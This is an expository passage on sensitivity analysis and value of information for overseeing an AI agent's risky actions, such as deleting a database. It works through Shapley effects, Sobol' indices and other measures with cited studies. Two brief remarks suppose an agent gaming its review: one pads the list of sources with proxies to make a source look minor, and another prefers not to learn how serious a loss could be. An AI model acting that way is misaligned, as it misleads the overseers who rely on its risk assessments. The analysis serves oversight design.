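With exact copies, p and q are always equal, so even the formula for the score is ambiguous. It can be written as Y = 1 + 2p + v/2 + pv, where v is the deviation of V, but 2q or p + q could equally well replace 2p.

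### Shapley effects

The most popular answer is to average over the orders, a method the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The statistician Art Owen applied it to variance in 2014, for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it for correlated inputs in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016), and the resulting shares are called Shapley effects.

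For a set of sources u, let val(u) be the share of the variance that learning all of them removes on average, Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y). The Shapley effect of source i is the amount by which adding i raises val, averaged over every order in which someone could learn the d sources:

Sh_i = Σ [|u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d!] × [val(u and i) − val(u)]

The sum runs over all sets u that do not contain i, and |u| is the number of sources in u. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in u come before i. With three sources there are six orders:

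| Order of learning | P | F | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, F, V | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| P, V, F | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| F, P, V | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| F, V, P | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| V, P, F | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| V, F, P | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

In the fifth row, for example, learning V removes 12% of the variance, P a further 59% and F the remaining 29%.

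When the sources are independent, the average is easier to compute because it divides each interaction equally among the sources involved. P gets its main effect of 0.25, half of its interaction with F (0.125), half of its interaction with V (0.031) and a third of the three-way interaction (0.021), for a total of 0.43. F also gets 0.43, and V gets 0.15.

Owen and Prieur list four properties that single out Shapley's method:

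- The shares add up to the whole.
- Two sources that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- A source that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If two quantities are added together, so are the shares.

No share can be negative either, since learning the value of one more source never reduces the variance explained. Exact copies always get equal shares, even if the formula multiplies one of them by a million and the other by 1. All of this holds no matter how the sources are correlated.

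The drawback is that a single number now combines what a source does alone, what it does in combination and what it reveals about other sources. When agreement between P and F rises from 50%, where they are independent, to 80%, the Shapley effect of P falls only from 0.43 to 0.39, but the further variance removed by checking F after P falls from 50% to 24%. Checking V after P would also remove 24%, even though the Shapley effects are 0.39 for F and 0.22 for V. When P and F are exact copies, F still ranks above V, at 0.36 to 0.28, although checking F after P removes no further variance.

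With independent sources, the Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total Sobol' indices, but with correlated sources it can fall outside that range. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) found that it stayed between the two indices in several simple correlated models, though the total index was sometimes the lower bound. For Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, however, the Shapley effect of X₃ was larger than both of its Sobol' indices when the correlation between X₁ and X₃ was roughly 0.66 to 0.77. They also conclude that Shapley effects do not precisely identify which input to investigate first.

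### Credit for something the score does not use

The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can assign a share of the variance to something that plays no part in the calculation. Return to the independent example and suppose that the server has a name tag reading "live" or "test", which matches P 90% of the time. The harm score is still P × F × V, so the tag has no effect on it. If we list the tag as a fourth source, the indices are:

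| Source | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Shapley effect without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: is the database live? | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| F: is a backup missing? | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| V: how serious is the loss? | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Name tag | 0.16 | 0 | 0.12 | – |

The tag's Shapley effect is 0.12. Listing the tag lowers the Shapley effect of P by 0.16 and slightly raises those of F and V. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Their example is a model whose output is X₁. A second input that the model never uses, but that has correlation ρ with X₁, gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, which is about 0.4 when the correlation is 0.9.

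The rule that a source adding nothing gets zero does not prevent this, because the tag adds nothing only when P is already known. In half of the orders, the tag comes before P and does help.

Whether the 0.12 is an error depends on the overseer's purpose. It is an error if the overseer wants to know what the harm score depends on. For example, an auditor checking that a scoring system doesn't use a customer's nationality could wrongly conclude that it does, because nationality is correlated with something the system legitimately uses. The 0.12 is also an error if the overseer wants to reduce the harm, since changing the tag to "test" would protect nothing.

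The shares also depend on which proxies are on the list. P and F have the same role in the formula, but F looks much more important when the list includes the tag. Adding an exact copy of P to the list would cut P's Shapley effect from 0.43 to 0.18. If the agent under review writes the list, it could make a source look minor by including several proxies for it.

The credit makes more sense if the overseer is deciding what to check. Reading the tag takes a moment, while establishing P might mean finding the database's owner. In this example, as long as P is unknown, reading the tag removes 64% as much variance as learning P would, whatever else the overseer has checked. If the tag is "test", the mean score drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and the chance of harm from 25% to 5%. An agent allowed to delete whenever the mean score is below 0.2 could then delete the database. But one in ten databases with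 a "test" tag is live, and that share could rise unnoticed if people stop updating the tags.

Even for this purpose, the right number is the tag's first-order index, 0.16, rather than 0.12, because it measures the share of the uncertainty that we would expect to remove by reading the tag first. The tag's total index of 0 means that it adds nothing once everything else is known. Iooss and Prieur use these two indices to recognize a proxy. If an input has a total index of 0 and a first-order index above 0, the calculation can do without it, but it is correlated with inputs that the calculation needs. I would therefore report the Sobol' indices alongside Shapley effects whenever sources are correlated, although the Sobol' indices then no longer sum to a meaningful total.

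### Grouping the correlated sources

The simplest fix is to treat P and F as one source, "what the inventory page got right". That source is independent of V, so the ordinary decomposition works again. With 80% agreement, the pair accounts for 71% of the variance, V for 12%, and the interaction between the pair and V for 18%.

Iooss and Prieur object that grouping gives no information about the individual inputs, as do Il Idrissi and colleagues. This matters if the overseer would have to check P and F separately, but less so if one action settles both, such as asking the administrator who maintains the page. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) describes a related measure that assigns an effect to a set of inputs as well as to each one, and accounts for their interaction.

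Grouping also requires the groups to be independent. If the same page listed how valuable the data was, V would have to go in the group too. The group would then contain every source and explain 100% of the variance, which wouldn't show which source the uncertainty came from.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues designed another measure, proportional marginal effects, to give unused inputs a share of exactly zero. It also averages over orders, but it gives some orders more weight than others. The steps are:

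1. For every set of sources, compute the total index, treating the set as a single source.
2. For each order, build up the set one source at a time and note how much each source adds to the total index.
3. Multiply together the total indices of the growing sets, and weight the order by 1 divided by that product.
4. Take the weighted average of what each source added.

An unused source has a total index of 0, which would mean dividing by zero, so Herin and colleagues extend the definition to cover that case. The name tag then gets 0, and P, F and V get 0.41, 0.41 and 0.19, the same shares they would get if the tag were not listed. In the example with 80% agreement, the shares are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, almost the same as the Shapley effects.

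The two measures can differ much more than that. Herin and colleagues analyze the sum Y = X₁ + βX₂ + X₃, in which X₂ and X₃ are correlated. If β is 10 and the correlation is close to 1, their formulas give Shapley effects of about 0.50 each for X₂ and X₃, but proportional marginal effects of about 0.98 for X₂ and 0.01 for X₃. The proportional marginal effects reflect X₂'s coefficient, which is ten times that of X₃. They would be a poor guide to what to check, since measuring X₃ would reveal nearly everything about X₂.

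Herin and colleagues recommend reading Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects together. An input with a Shapley effect above zero and a proportional marginal effect of zero influences the result only through its correlation with other inputs. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies both measures to estimates of the radiation dose that organs receive in CT scans.

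### Putting causes first

Shapley effects give every order equal weight. Herin and colleagues quote Shapley's description of his method as resting on "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". An overseer who knows why two sources are correlated can do better by averaging only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. The shares still add up to 1 and none is negative, whichever orders the overseer keeps.

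Suppose P and F are correlated because the company decides whether to make backups after deciding what a database is for. We then use only the three of the six orders in the table above that put P before F. Averaging them gives P 0.51, F 0.27 and V 0.22. The shared part now counts toward P because P produced it. Assuming the opposite causal order would swap the figures for P and F, so a wrong assumption gives a misleading answer.

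With the inventory page, neither P nor F causes the other, but both depend on whether the page is current, so we can list that as a source too. Suppose the page is equally likely to be current or outdated, and each entry is right about 89% of the time when the page is current and wrong about 89% of the time when it is outdated. That produces the 80% agreement. If we put the page first, it gets 0.44, P and F get 0.15 each, and V gets 0.26.

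Like the name tag, the page's condition is not part of the harm score, so its proportional marginal effect is 0. Its ordinary Shapley effect is 0.19. Finding out whether the page is current would remove 44% of the variance, nearly as much as checking P directly, and might only require looking at the date of the last edit. A rule that always gave zero to sources outside the harm score would therefore hide one of the best checks available.

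### Decompositions built for correlated sources

Other researchers have extended Hoeffding's decomposition itself. They require each interaction to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its sources, but they no longer require all the terms to be uncorrelated with each other. For example, the interaction of P and F must be uncorrelated with any function of P alone or F alone, but the main effects of P and F may be correlated.

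Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, show how to compute such a decomposition exactly when each source has a limited number of values. They build each term from functions that equal plus or minus 1, or 0, divided by the probability of the combination in question. For P and F, that means 1/0.4 where they agree and −1/0.1 where they don't. Scaling this to fit the harm score gives an interaction of 0.2 where they agree and −0.8 where they don't. The mean score for a live database with no backup is then 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2, as it should be. The whole variance divides as follows:

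| Part of the score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.25 | 18% |
| F alone | 0.25 | 18% |
| Overlap between those two | 0.30 | 22% |
| V alone | 0.16 | 12% |
| P with F | 0.16 | 12% |
| P with V, and F with V | 0.125 | 9% |
| Overlap between those two | 0.075 | 6% |
| P, F and V together | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | 1.36 | 100% |

This repair is the most informative because it separates correlation from interaction. About 28% of the variance is overlap, which can't be attributed to either P or F alone.

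Dividing up the overlap to get one number per source can give a source negative importance, as Owen and Prieur point out, because the overlap can be negative. Suppose a score is 2A + B, where A and B each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.8. Giving each source the variance of its own term plus half of the overlap assigns 133% of the score's variance to A and −33% to B. A source that the score never used would get 0 and rank above B.

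In Ferrere and colleagues' version, the decomposition is unique only if every combination of values can occur, which rules out exact copies. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove uniqueness more generally, provided that no group of inputs completely determines another and the dependence between groups is not too extreme. They add that their result depends on which terms they require to be uncorrelated, and that another choice could lead to a different decomposition.

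### The cost of computing them

Computing Shapley effects for d sources requires val for 2^d − 1 sets of sources, which is 7 for three sources, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Going through the orders one by one takes even more work for ten sources, which have 3,628,800 orders.

Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss give the number of model runs for a sampling method that covers every order of the sources as N + d!(d − 1)N_v N_p, where d is the number of sources. N is the sample size used for the overall distribution, N_v is the number of times the method fixes the known sources, and N_p is the number of times it redraws the others each time. With ten sources, an N_v of 1,000 and an N_p of 3, the method needs about 98 billion runs. Drawing 1,000 orders at random and fixing the known sources only once for each set reduces this to 27,000 plus N, but makes the estimates less precise.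 Iooss and Prieur used 730,000 runs on a test function with only three inputs.

Researchers have found several ways to economize:

- Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, estimate val once for each set and reuse it for every source, which gave more accurate results for the same number of runs. They can also work from a fixed sample of past cases, by treating the most similar cases as if they were fresh draws.
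- Iooss and Prieur replaced the model with a fast statistical approximation. One fitted to 200 runs gave satisfactory estimates, but accuracy fell off quickly with fewer.
- Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, compute exact Shapley values in a time that grows only with the square of the number of inputs. Their method needs a model made of mutually uncorrelated terms, which correlated sources generally don't provide.

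Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, still describe estimating Shapley effects accurately with a reasonable amount of computation as "very challenging". They are writing about engineering simulations in which a single run can take days and failures are rare.

Analyzing an agent's safety judgment can take much less computation. Once a language model has scored all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no sources, computing the 1,023 values of val is ordinary arithmetic, and trying a different correlation requires no new scores. Ferrere and colleagues' full decomposition is practical up to about 10,000 combinations, or 13 yes-or-no sources.

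Estimating the probabilities is harder. Ten independent yes-or-no sources require ten probabilities, but ten correlated ones can require 1,023. Few companies have enough records of past deletions to estimate that many. An overseer without good records can still vary the assumed correlation and see whether the advice changes. In the database example, P or F is the best first check at every level of agreement in the table of indices. After P, the best second check is F if P and F agree less than 80% of the time, and V if they agree more often.

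## Choosing a protection system: which uncertainty could change the decision

So far, the best check has been the one that removes the most variance from the harm score. But an overseer also has to choose an action, and a check can remove a lot of variance without affecting that choice. Oakley (2009) warned in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models* that the variance of a model's output may not reflect how uncertain we are about which decision is best.

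Information value ranks sources by how much learning them would improve the decision. For a source X_i it is

IV(X_i) = E[max_a E[u(X, a) | X_i]] − max_a E[u(X, a)]

where X stands for all the sources, a for an action and u(X, a) for how good the outcome would be. The last term is what the overseer can expect from the best action on present knowledge. For the first term, the overseer learns X_i, picks the best action given the answer, and averages the results over all the answers that might come back. The difference cannot be negative, because the overseer can always ignore the answer and act as planned. It is also in the units of the decision, such as euros, so the overseer can compare it with the price of the check.

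Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed this ranking for medical decisions. They objected that earlier measures reflected only how likely a decision was to change. Many changes gain very little, for instance when two treatments are almost equally good. Information value is the probability that the decision changes multiplied by the average gain when it does.

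### Three protection systems

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, work through a choice among three systems that protect against an extreme load, such as a flood. If the highest load stays below a system's strength, there is no damage. If it goes above, the damage is the excess multiplied by a cost that averages 30 million euros per unit. Each system's strength is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, and the stronger systems cost more to build. Costs and losses are in millions of euros:

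| System | Average strength | Building cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 5.31 | 18.31 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 0.84 | 15.84 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 0.12 | 17.12 |

System 2 has the lowest total, so it is the one to build on present knowledge. Straub and colleagues then calculated what it would be worth to learn each of five unknowns first:

| Unknown | Information value (thousand euros) | Chance that learning it changes the choice |
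|---|---|---|
| Strength of system 1 | 459 | 36% |
| Typical size of the load | 336 | 37% |
| Strength of system 2 | 81 | 7% |
| Cost per unit of excess load | 2 | 1% |
| Strength of system 3 | 0 | 0% |

The most valuable thing to learn is the strength of system 1, which currently ranks last. It costs 2 million euros less than system 2, and its only drawback is that it may be too weak. If a test lowered the estimate of its expected loss below 2.84 million euros, its total would fall below system 2's 15.84 million, and the buyer should switch. On the example's figures, this requires a strength above about 10.3. If the result is lower, the buyer builds system 2 as planned.

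Testing system 3 is pointless because the system costs 17 million euros even if it never fails, which is more than the expected total cost of system 2. The cost per unit of excess load is very uncertain, but system 1 becomes the best choice only if that cost is less than half its average, and system 3 only if it is nearly three times its average. Learning the typical load changes the choice about as often as learning the strength of system 1, but it is worth less because the average gain from a change is about 0.9 million euros instead of 1.3 million.

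A variance analysis could easily miss the uncertainty about the strength of system 1. A buyer who has provisionally chosen system 2 would naturally analyze the loss under system 2, which doesn't depend on the strength of system 1. The first-order and total indices for that strength would therefore both be 0. If the buyer analyzed the loss under system 1 instead, both indices for the strength of system 2 would be 0.

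Comparing two options directly helps only if the comparison includes the option whose uncertainty could change the decision. In *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, Chávez and Henrion (2013) estimate the value of information from the difference between the best and second-best options, which makes the calculation feasible for very large models. Here the second-best option is system 3, so their basic method would also give the strength of system 1 a value of 0. They acknowledge that comparing only two options is a limitation.

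Knowing in advance the load that will actually occur would be worth 1.88 million euros, about twice as much as knowing all five unknowns in the table together (0.92 million). But nobody can find out how high next century's highest flood will be, so Straub and colleagues leave the load out of the table and measure the other values against the 0.92 million.

### Large shares of variance that change nothing

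Straub and colleagues also apply the method to choosing a site for Switzerland's nuclear waste. They compare three sites on one criterion, the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising has a large first-order index at every site, since faster uplift means more erosion. But its information value is 0, because the same site has the lowest probability of exposure whatever the rate. Every other unknown in the model also has an information value of 0, so more data on any of them would not change the ranking, though correcting an error in the model itself might.

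Their other case, a hypothetical decision about a flood basin on the Danube, shows how the value of information depends on the rest of the decision. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the basin's expected net benefit is 6.8 million euros. Indirect flood damage, the most important of the three unknowns they report, accounts for 34% of the variance, and learning its amount would be worth 215,000 euros. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rises to 27.7 million euros. Indirect damage still accounts for 34% of the variance, but learning its amount would be worth practically nothing, because no plausible amount would make the basin a bad investment.

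In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) reexamined a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysis varied the inputs one or two at a time, and the choice appeared sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen found that learning the true value of any one of those five would add less than 1.2% to the expected 108 weeks. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysis had not flagged. As with the protection systems, this input concerned an option that nobody was planning to choose. Felli and Hazen inferred the probability distributions from ranges and comments in the original paper, so their figures are approximate.

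### The database again, with a cost for holding off

In the database example with independent sources, the harm score is Y = P × F × V, where P stands for a live database, F for a missing backup and V for the seriousness of the loss. Calculating information values also requires k, the harm from not deleting, in the same units as Y. This harm could be a delayed job or a full disk. The agent should delete if the mean of Y is below k and hold off if it is above.

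Suppose k is 0.8. The mean score is 0.5, so the agent deletes, with an expected loss of 0.5. If it first learns P, then half the time the database is a test copy and deleting it causes no loss. Otherwise the mean score rises to 1, so the agent holds off, with a loss of 0.8. The expected loss is now 0.4, so learning P is worth 0.1. The table gives the same calculation for other combinations and values of k.

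| What the overseer learns | Variance removed | Value at k = 0.4 | Value at k = 0.8 | Value at k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P alone, or F alone | 25% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| V alone | 6% | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| P and F | 75% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| P and V, or F and V | 37.5% | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| All three | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.225 |

At k = 0.8, learning V alone is worth nothing, since the mean score becomes 0.25 or 0.75 and the agent deletes in both cases. V is also worth nothing to an overseer who already knows P and F. If the database is live and has no backup, the score is at least 1, and the agent should hold off however serious the loss would be. The total index of V is 0.25, but all of that variance comes from this case, where the decision is already clear. V is useful only when the overseer has partial knowledge of P and F, for example when they know that the database is live but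 cannot test the backup. Both the mean score, 0.5 or 1.5, and the decision then depend on V.

At k = 1.2, checking P or F alone gains nothing, because even a live database has a mean score of only 1. Checking both gains 0.2. An overseer who ran only the checks that were worthwhile on their own would therefore run neither. A better plan is to check P, and then F only if the database is live. This takes 1.5 checks on average and still gains 0.2, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each check is less than about 0.13.

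Two checks together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. At k = 0.4, P and F are worth 0.2 each but only 0.3 together. The agent would otherwise hold off, and one good result is enough for it to go ahead, so the second check partly duplicates the first. At the higher values of k, the agent would otherwise delete, and two bad results are a much stronger reason to stop than one.

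### Why squared error gives back the first-order index

Variance indices are a special case of information value. Suppose that instead of allowing or blocking an action, the overseer has to report a number a for the harm score, and the penalty is the squared error, (Y − a)². The expected penalty is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The best report is therefore the mean, E[Y], and the expected penalty is Var(Y). After learning X_i, the overseer reports the new mean, E[Y | X_i], and faces an expected penalty of Var(Y | X_i). Averaging over the possible answers and applying the law of total variance gives

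IV(X_i) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X_i)] = Var(E[Y | X_i])

Someone who knew every source would report Y exactly and incur no penalty, so the value of learning all the sources is Var(Y). Dividing the value of learning X_i alone by Var(Y) gives its relative information value, Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y), which is the first-order index. This result does not require the sources to be independent.

The database example confirms this. Without any checks, the overseer reports 0.5 and expects a penalty of 1. After learning P, the overseer either reports 0 for a test copy and expects no penalty, or reports 1 for a live database and expects a penalty of 1.5. The average expected penalty is then 0.75, so learning P reduces it by 0.25, which is P's first-order index.

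For a single answer x, the gain is the squared shift in the mean, (E[Y | X_i = x] − E[Y])². Straub and colleagues call this gain the conditional variance, but the conditional variance is the penalty that remains after learning the answer. An earlier paper, *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021), derives the gain correctly.

Under the same penalty, the total index measures the value of learning about a source for someone who already knows all the others. A person choosing what to check first is seldom in that position. Oakley and O'Hagan (2004), in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis of complex models*, recommend the first-order index for directing research and do not think the total index has a comparable use.

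Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, and it penalizes errors even when they make no practical difference. It is poorly suited to decisions about allowing or blocking an action, because overestimating the harm of something the overseer would block anyway doesn't change the decision. It fits better when the decision is a quantity that someone can adjust. Straub and colleagues tested this with a version of their example in which the buyer can choose any strength. The three unknowns had relative information values of 47%, 39% and 6% and first-order indices of 30%, 26% and 2%, so both measures ranked them in the same order.

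### The case for variance indices

Variance indices have the advantage of needing no utilities or list of options. MUCM's *Discussion*, part of a toolkit for analyzing computer simulations, calls them very natural when there is no explicit decision to make. It adds that information value, unlike variance, can't be split into main effects and interactions, even for independent inputs. If the possible decisions are "delete" and "hold off", for example, there is no average decision to measure a main effect against.

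Some analyses are not tied to a decision. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, combined surveys, registers and expert opinion to estimate how many men who have sex with men in London had HIV. Many policies might draw on such an estimate, so they used its variance as the loss. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, generalize this approach in reply to the defenders. An analyst who only makes forecasts can treat the forecast as the decision and the scoring rule as the loss. On this view, an analyst who uses variance indices has chosen squared error as the loss, perhaps without noticing.

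Straub and colleagues remark that analysts also choose measures out of habit, often picking one they know or one their field traditionally uses. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) reviews research on investments that a company can delay, expand or abandon. Although this field is entirely about decisions, its researchers have used only variance-based methods to rank a model's inputs from its simulated results.

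The need for a list of options is a more serious difficulty, because a missing option can distort every information value. Suppose the agent in the database example could also make a fresh backup before deleting, at a loss of 0.1. At k = 0.8, making the backup is the best action, and learning both P and F is worth only 0.075 instead of 0.3. The variance indices of the original deletion stay the same. An overseer who forgot about the fresh backup would investigate too much when making the backup would be better.

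People can often decide what to check first without agreeing on how bad each possible error would be. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou suggest reporting the information values for a range of thresholds when analysts cannot settle on a loss function. In the database example, P and F are each worth more than V at every k between 0 and 1, so two people who choose different values of k in that range can still agree to check P or F before V. Above 1, no single source is worth anything.

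That won't always happen. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou analyzed whether to reinforce a column that might fail under load. When reinforcing cost a thousandth as much as a failure, the force along the column was the least valuable of the four unknowns to learn, with 8% of the summed information values. When reinforcing cost a tenth as much, it ranked second, with 28%.

Information value is usually a better guide than variance indices for an overseer with one action waiting for approval, because the options are few and k can be varied. Variance indices suit a developer testing a harm scorer before anyone knows which decisions it will support.

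### Imperfect checks

Most checks are imperfect. For example, a test restore may succeed on a small sample of the data and fail on the rest. The same formula gives the value of an imperfect check if its result is treated as one more source, correlated with what the check measures. An imperfect check is never worth more than learning for certain what it measures. In the Danube example, any study of indirect damage is therefore worth at most 215,000 euros, and a study that costs more can be ruled out without further analysis.

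Suppose the server's name tag is right 90% of the time and k is 0.8. The agent deletes if the tag is "test", which gives a mean score of 0.1, and holds off if it is "live", which gives a mean score of 0.9. Using the tag lowers the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.45, so the tag is worth 0.05, half as much as learning P for certain.

If the tag were right only 80% of the time, it would not help the agent decide. A "live" tag would raise the mean score to 0.8, which only equals the penalty for holding off, so the agent would have no reason to stop. The tag would still remove 9% of the variance. Judged by variance removed, any check correlated with the truth looks useful, even if its result could never change what the agent does.

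The kind of error a check makes matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose two checks are each right 90% of the time. The first never misses a live database but reports a fifth of the test copies as live, while the second never raises a false alarm but reports a fifth of the live databases as test copies. At k = 0.8, the first has a value of 0.02 and the second 0.08. A false alarm makes the agent hold off unnecessarily, which adds a loss of 0.8. A miss adds only 0.2, because the agent deletes at an expected loss of 1 when it could have held off at a loss of 0.8. At k = 0.2, where the loss from holding off is small, the two values are reversed.

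When an overseer can decide how thorough a check should be, Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing the study size for which the value of the information exceeds its cost by the most. In the protection-system example, the value of measuring past loads rises with the number of measurements toward 336,000 euros, the value of knowing the typical load exactly. Each further measurement costs about the same but adds less value, so eventually another one would cost more than it adds.

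### Harm thresholds and rare disasters

Safety rules often use a fixed limit instead of a comparison of costs. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou recommend treating that limit as the point at which the decision changes. In the database example, this means setting k equal to the limit.

Information can have negative value when the limit on deletion is set separately from the actual losses. Suppose holding off causes a loss of 0.8, but a rule forbids deletion when the mean score is 0.6 or more. Without any checks, the mean is 0.5 and the agent may delete. If it learns V, then half the time the mean rises to 0.75 and the rule makes it hold off, with a loss of 0.8. The expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.525. An agent that cared only about expected loss would be better off not finding out how serious the loss could be, which is a good reason for someone else to decide which checks it must make.

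Sometimes the overseer cares only about whether the harm crosses a line. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, describe indices for this purpose. They replace the output Y with a variable that is 1 if Y exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise, then calculate the usual indices, which they call target Sobol' indices. If the line has a probability p of being crossed, the variance to divide is p(1 − p). For the database, with independent sources:

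| What the index measures | Probability | First-order, P and F | Total, P and F | First-order, V | Total, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm score itself | – | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Any harm (score above 0) | 25% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Serious harm (score above 2) | 12.5% | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

V is irrelevant to whether there is any harm, but it matters as much as P and F to whether the harm is serious.

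The same replacement gives target Shapley effects for correlated sources. If P and F agree 80% of the time, the target Shapley effects for serious harm are 0.27 each for P and F and 0.46 for V. V therefore has the largest effect for serious harm, although it has the smallest for the harm score. P and F largely duplicate each other, and only V separates a minor loss from a serious one.

Ordinary random sampling hardly ever produces a rare disaster. Monteiro and colleagues give a rule of thumb that an event with a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million runs to estimate within 10%. Specialized methods steer the sampling toward failures, and a set of failures is enough to calculate the indices. By Bayes' rule,

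P(disaster | x) = P(disaster) × (frequency of x among disasters) / (frequency of x overall)

If 90% of disastrous deletions involved a missing backup, for example, but only 10% of databases lack one, a disaster is nine times as likely when the backup is missing as it is on average. The same formula gives information values, because it shows how far each answer would change the probability of disaster. In one example with four unknowns, Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou found that 100 simulated failures were enough to estimate these values. Repeated estimates varied by 6% to 8% for the three most important unknowns, and by 22% for the least important.

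Threshold indices treat every crossing alike, whether the score is just over the threshold or a hundred times higher. Information value takes the size of the harm into account, which makes it very sensitive to guesses about the worst case. Suppose the chance that the database is live and the chance that the backup is missing are each one in ten, and k is 0.8. If the worst value of V is 3, learning whether the database is live (P) is worth nothing on its own, because the mean score would be only 0.2 even if it were live. If the worst value is 300, the agent should hold off unless it learns more, and learning P is worth 0.72. The indices for serious harm are the same in both cases. When nobody can put a credible number on the worst outcome, the indices give the steadier ranking, provided people can agree on where to set the threshold.

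## Ambiguous requests: telling unclear instructions from missing knowledge

In the database examples, the agent knew what the user wanted. Suppose a user now writes "Delete the old logs", and the agent sees two equally likely meanings. The user may want to remove debugging logs more than 90 days old, which has a 2% chance of doing harm. Or the user may mean every log from a server the company has retired, including its audit records, which has a 60% chance of doing harm. The overall chance of harm is 31%, but asking the user which they meant would change it to either 2% or 60%.

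Most research on this problem uses factual questions rather than risky commands. A language model's answers vary both when a question is ambiguous and when the model doesn't know the answer, and researchers want to tell these two cases apart.

### Comparing clarified versions of a request

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method that later work extends or corrects. Its example is the question "Who is the president of this country?" One language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US." The model under test then answers each clarified version several times. If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the original question was ambiguous. If they vary within a version, the model is uncertain even after the question has been clarified.

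Hou and colleagues measure variation by entropy, which is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally frequent. With Y for the answer and C for the clarification,

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

The first term on the right is the mutual information, the average reduction in entropy from knowing the clarification. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so the total entropy is 1 bit. If it always gives one answer when the clarification is the US and the other when it is France, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero. If it still gives each answer half the time once the country is specified, the entire bit is in the second term.

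An older approach is to train several models and compare their answers to the same question. Hou and colleagues instead use one model and vary the question, which takes far less compute with large language models. They can also clarify only the instruction or only the question to find out which one is unclear.

They tested the method on AmbigQA, a set of questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. The usual measure for such tests is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is chance. Clarification scored 0.72. The alternatives, which included asking the model outright whether the question was ambiguous, all scored about 0.55 or less. With the dataset's own clarifications in place of generated ones, the method scored 0.90. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the generated clarifications,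 not from the way of comparing answers. (The tests used GPT-3.5, so the differences between methods are more informative than the levels.)

This dependence on the clarifications is a serious weakness in a safety check. If the model that clarifies "Delete the old logs" produces only versions about debugging logs and none about the audit records, the request will appear clear, with a 2% chance of harm.

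### The dispute over "reducible"

Hou and colleagues call the uncertainty due to ambiguity aleatoric, because no amount of training would reveal which country the user had in mind. They call the rest epistemic, though they acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition. But an agent can ask the user what they meant, so the aleatoric uncertainty is reducible for the agent.

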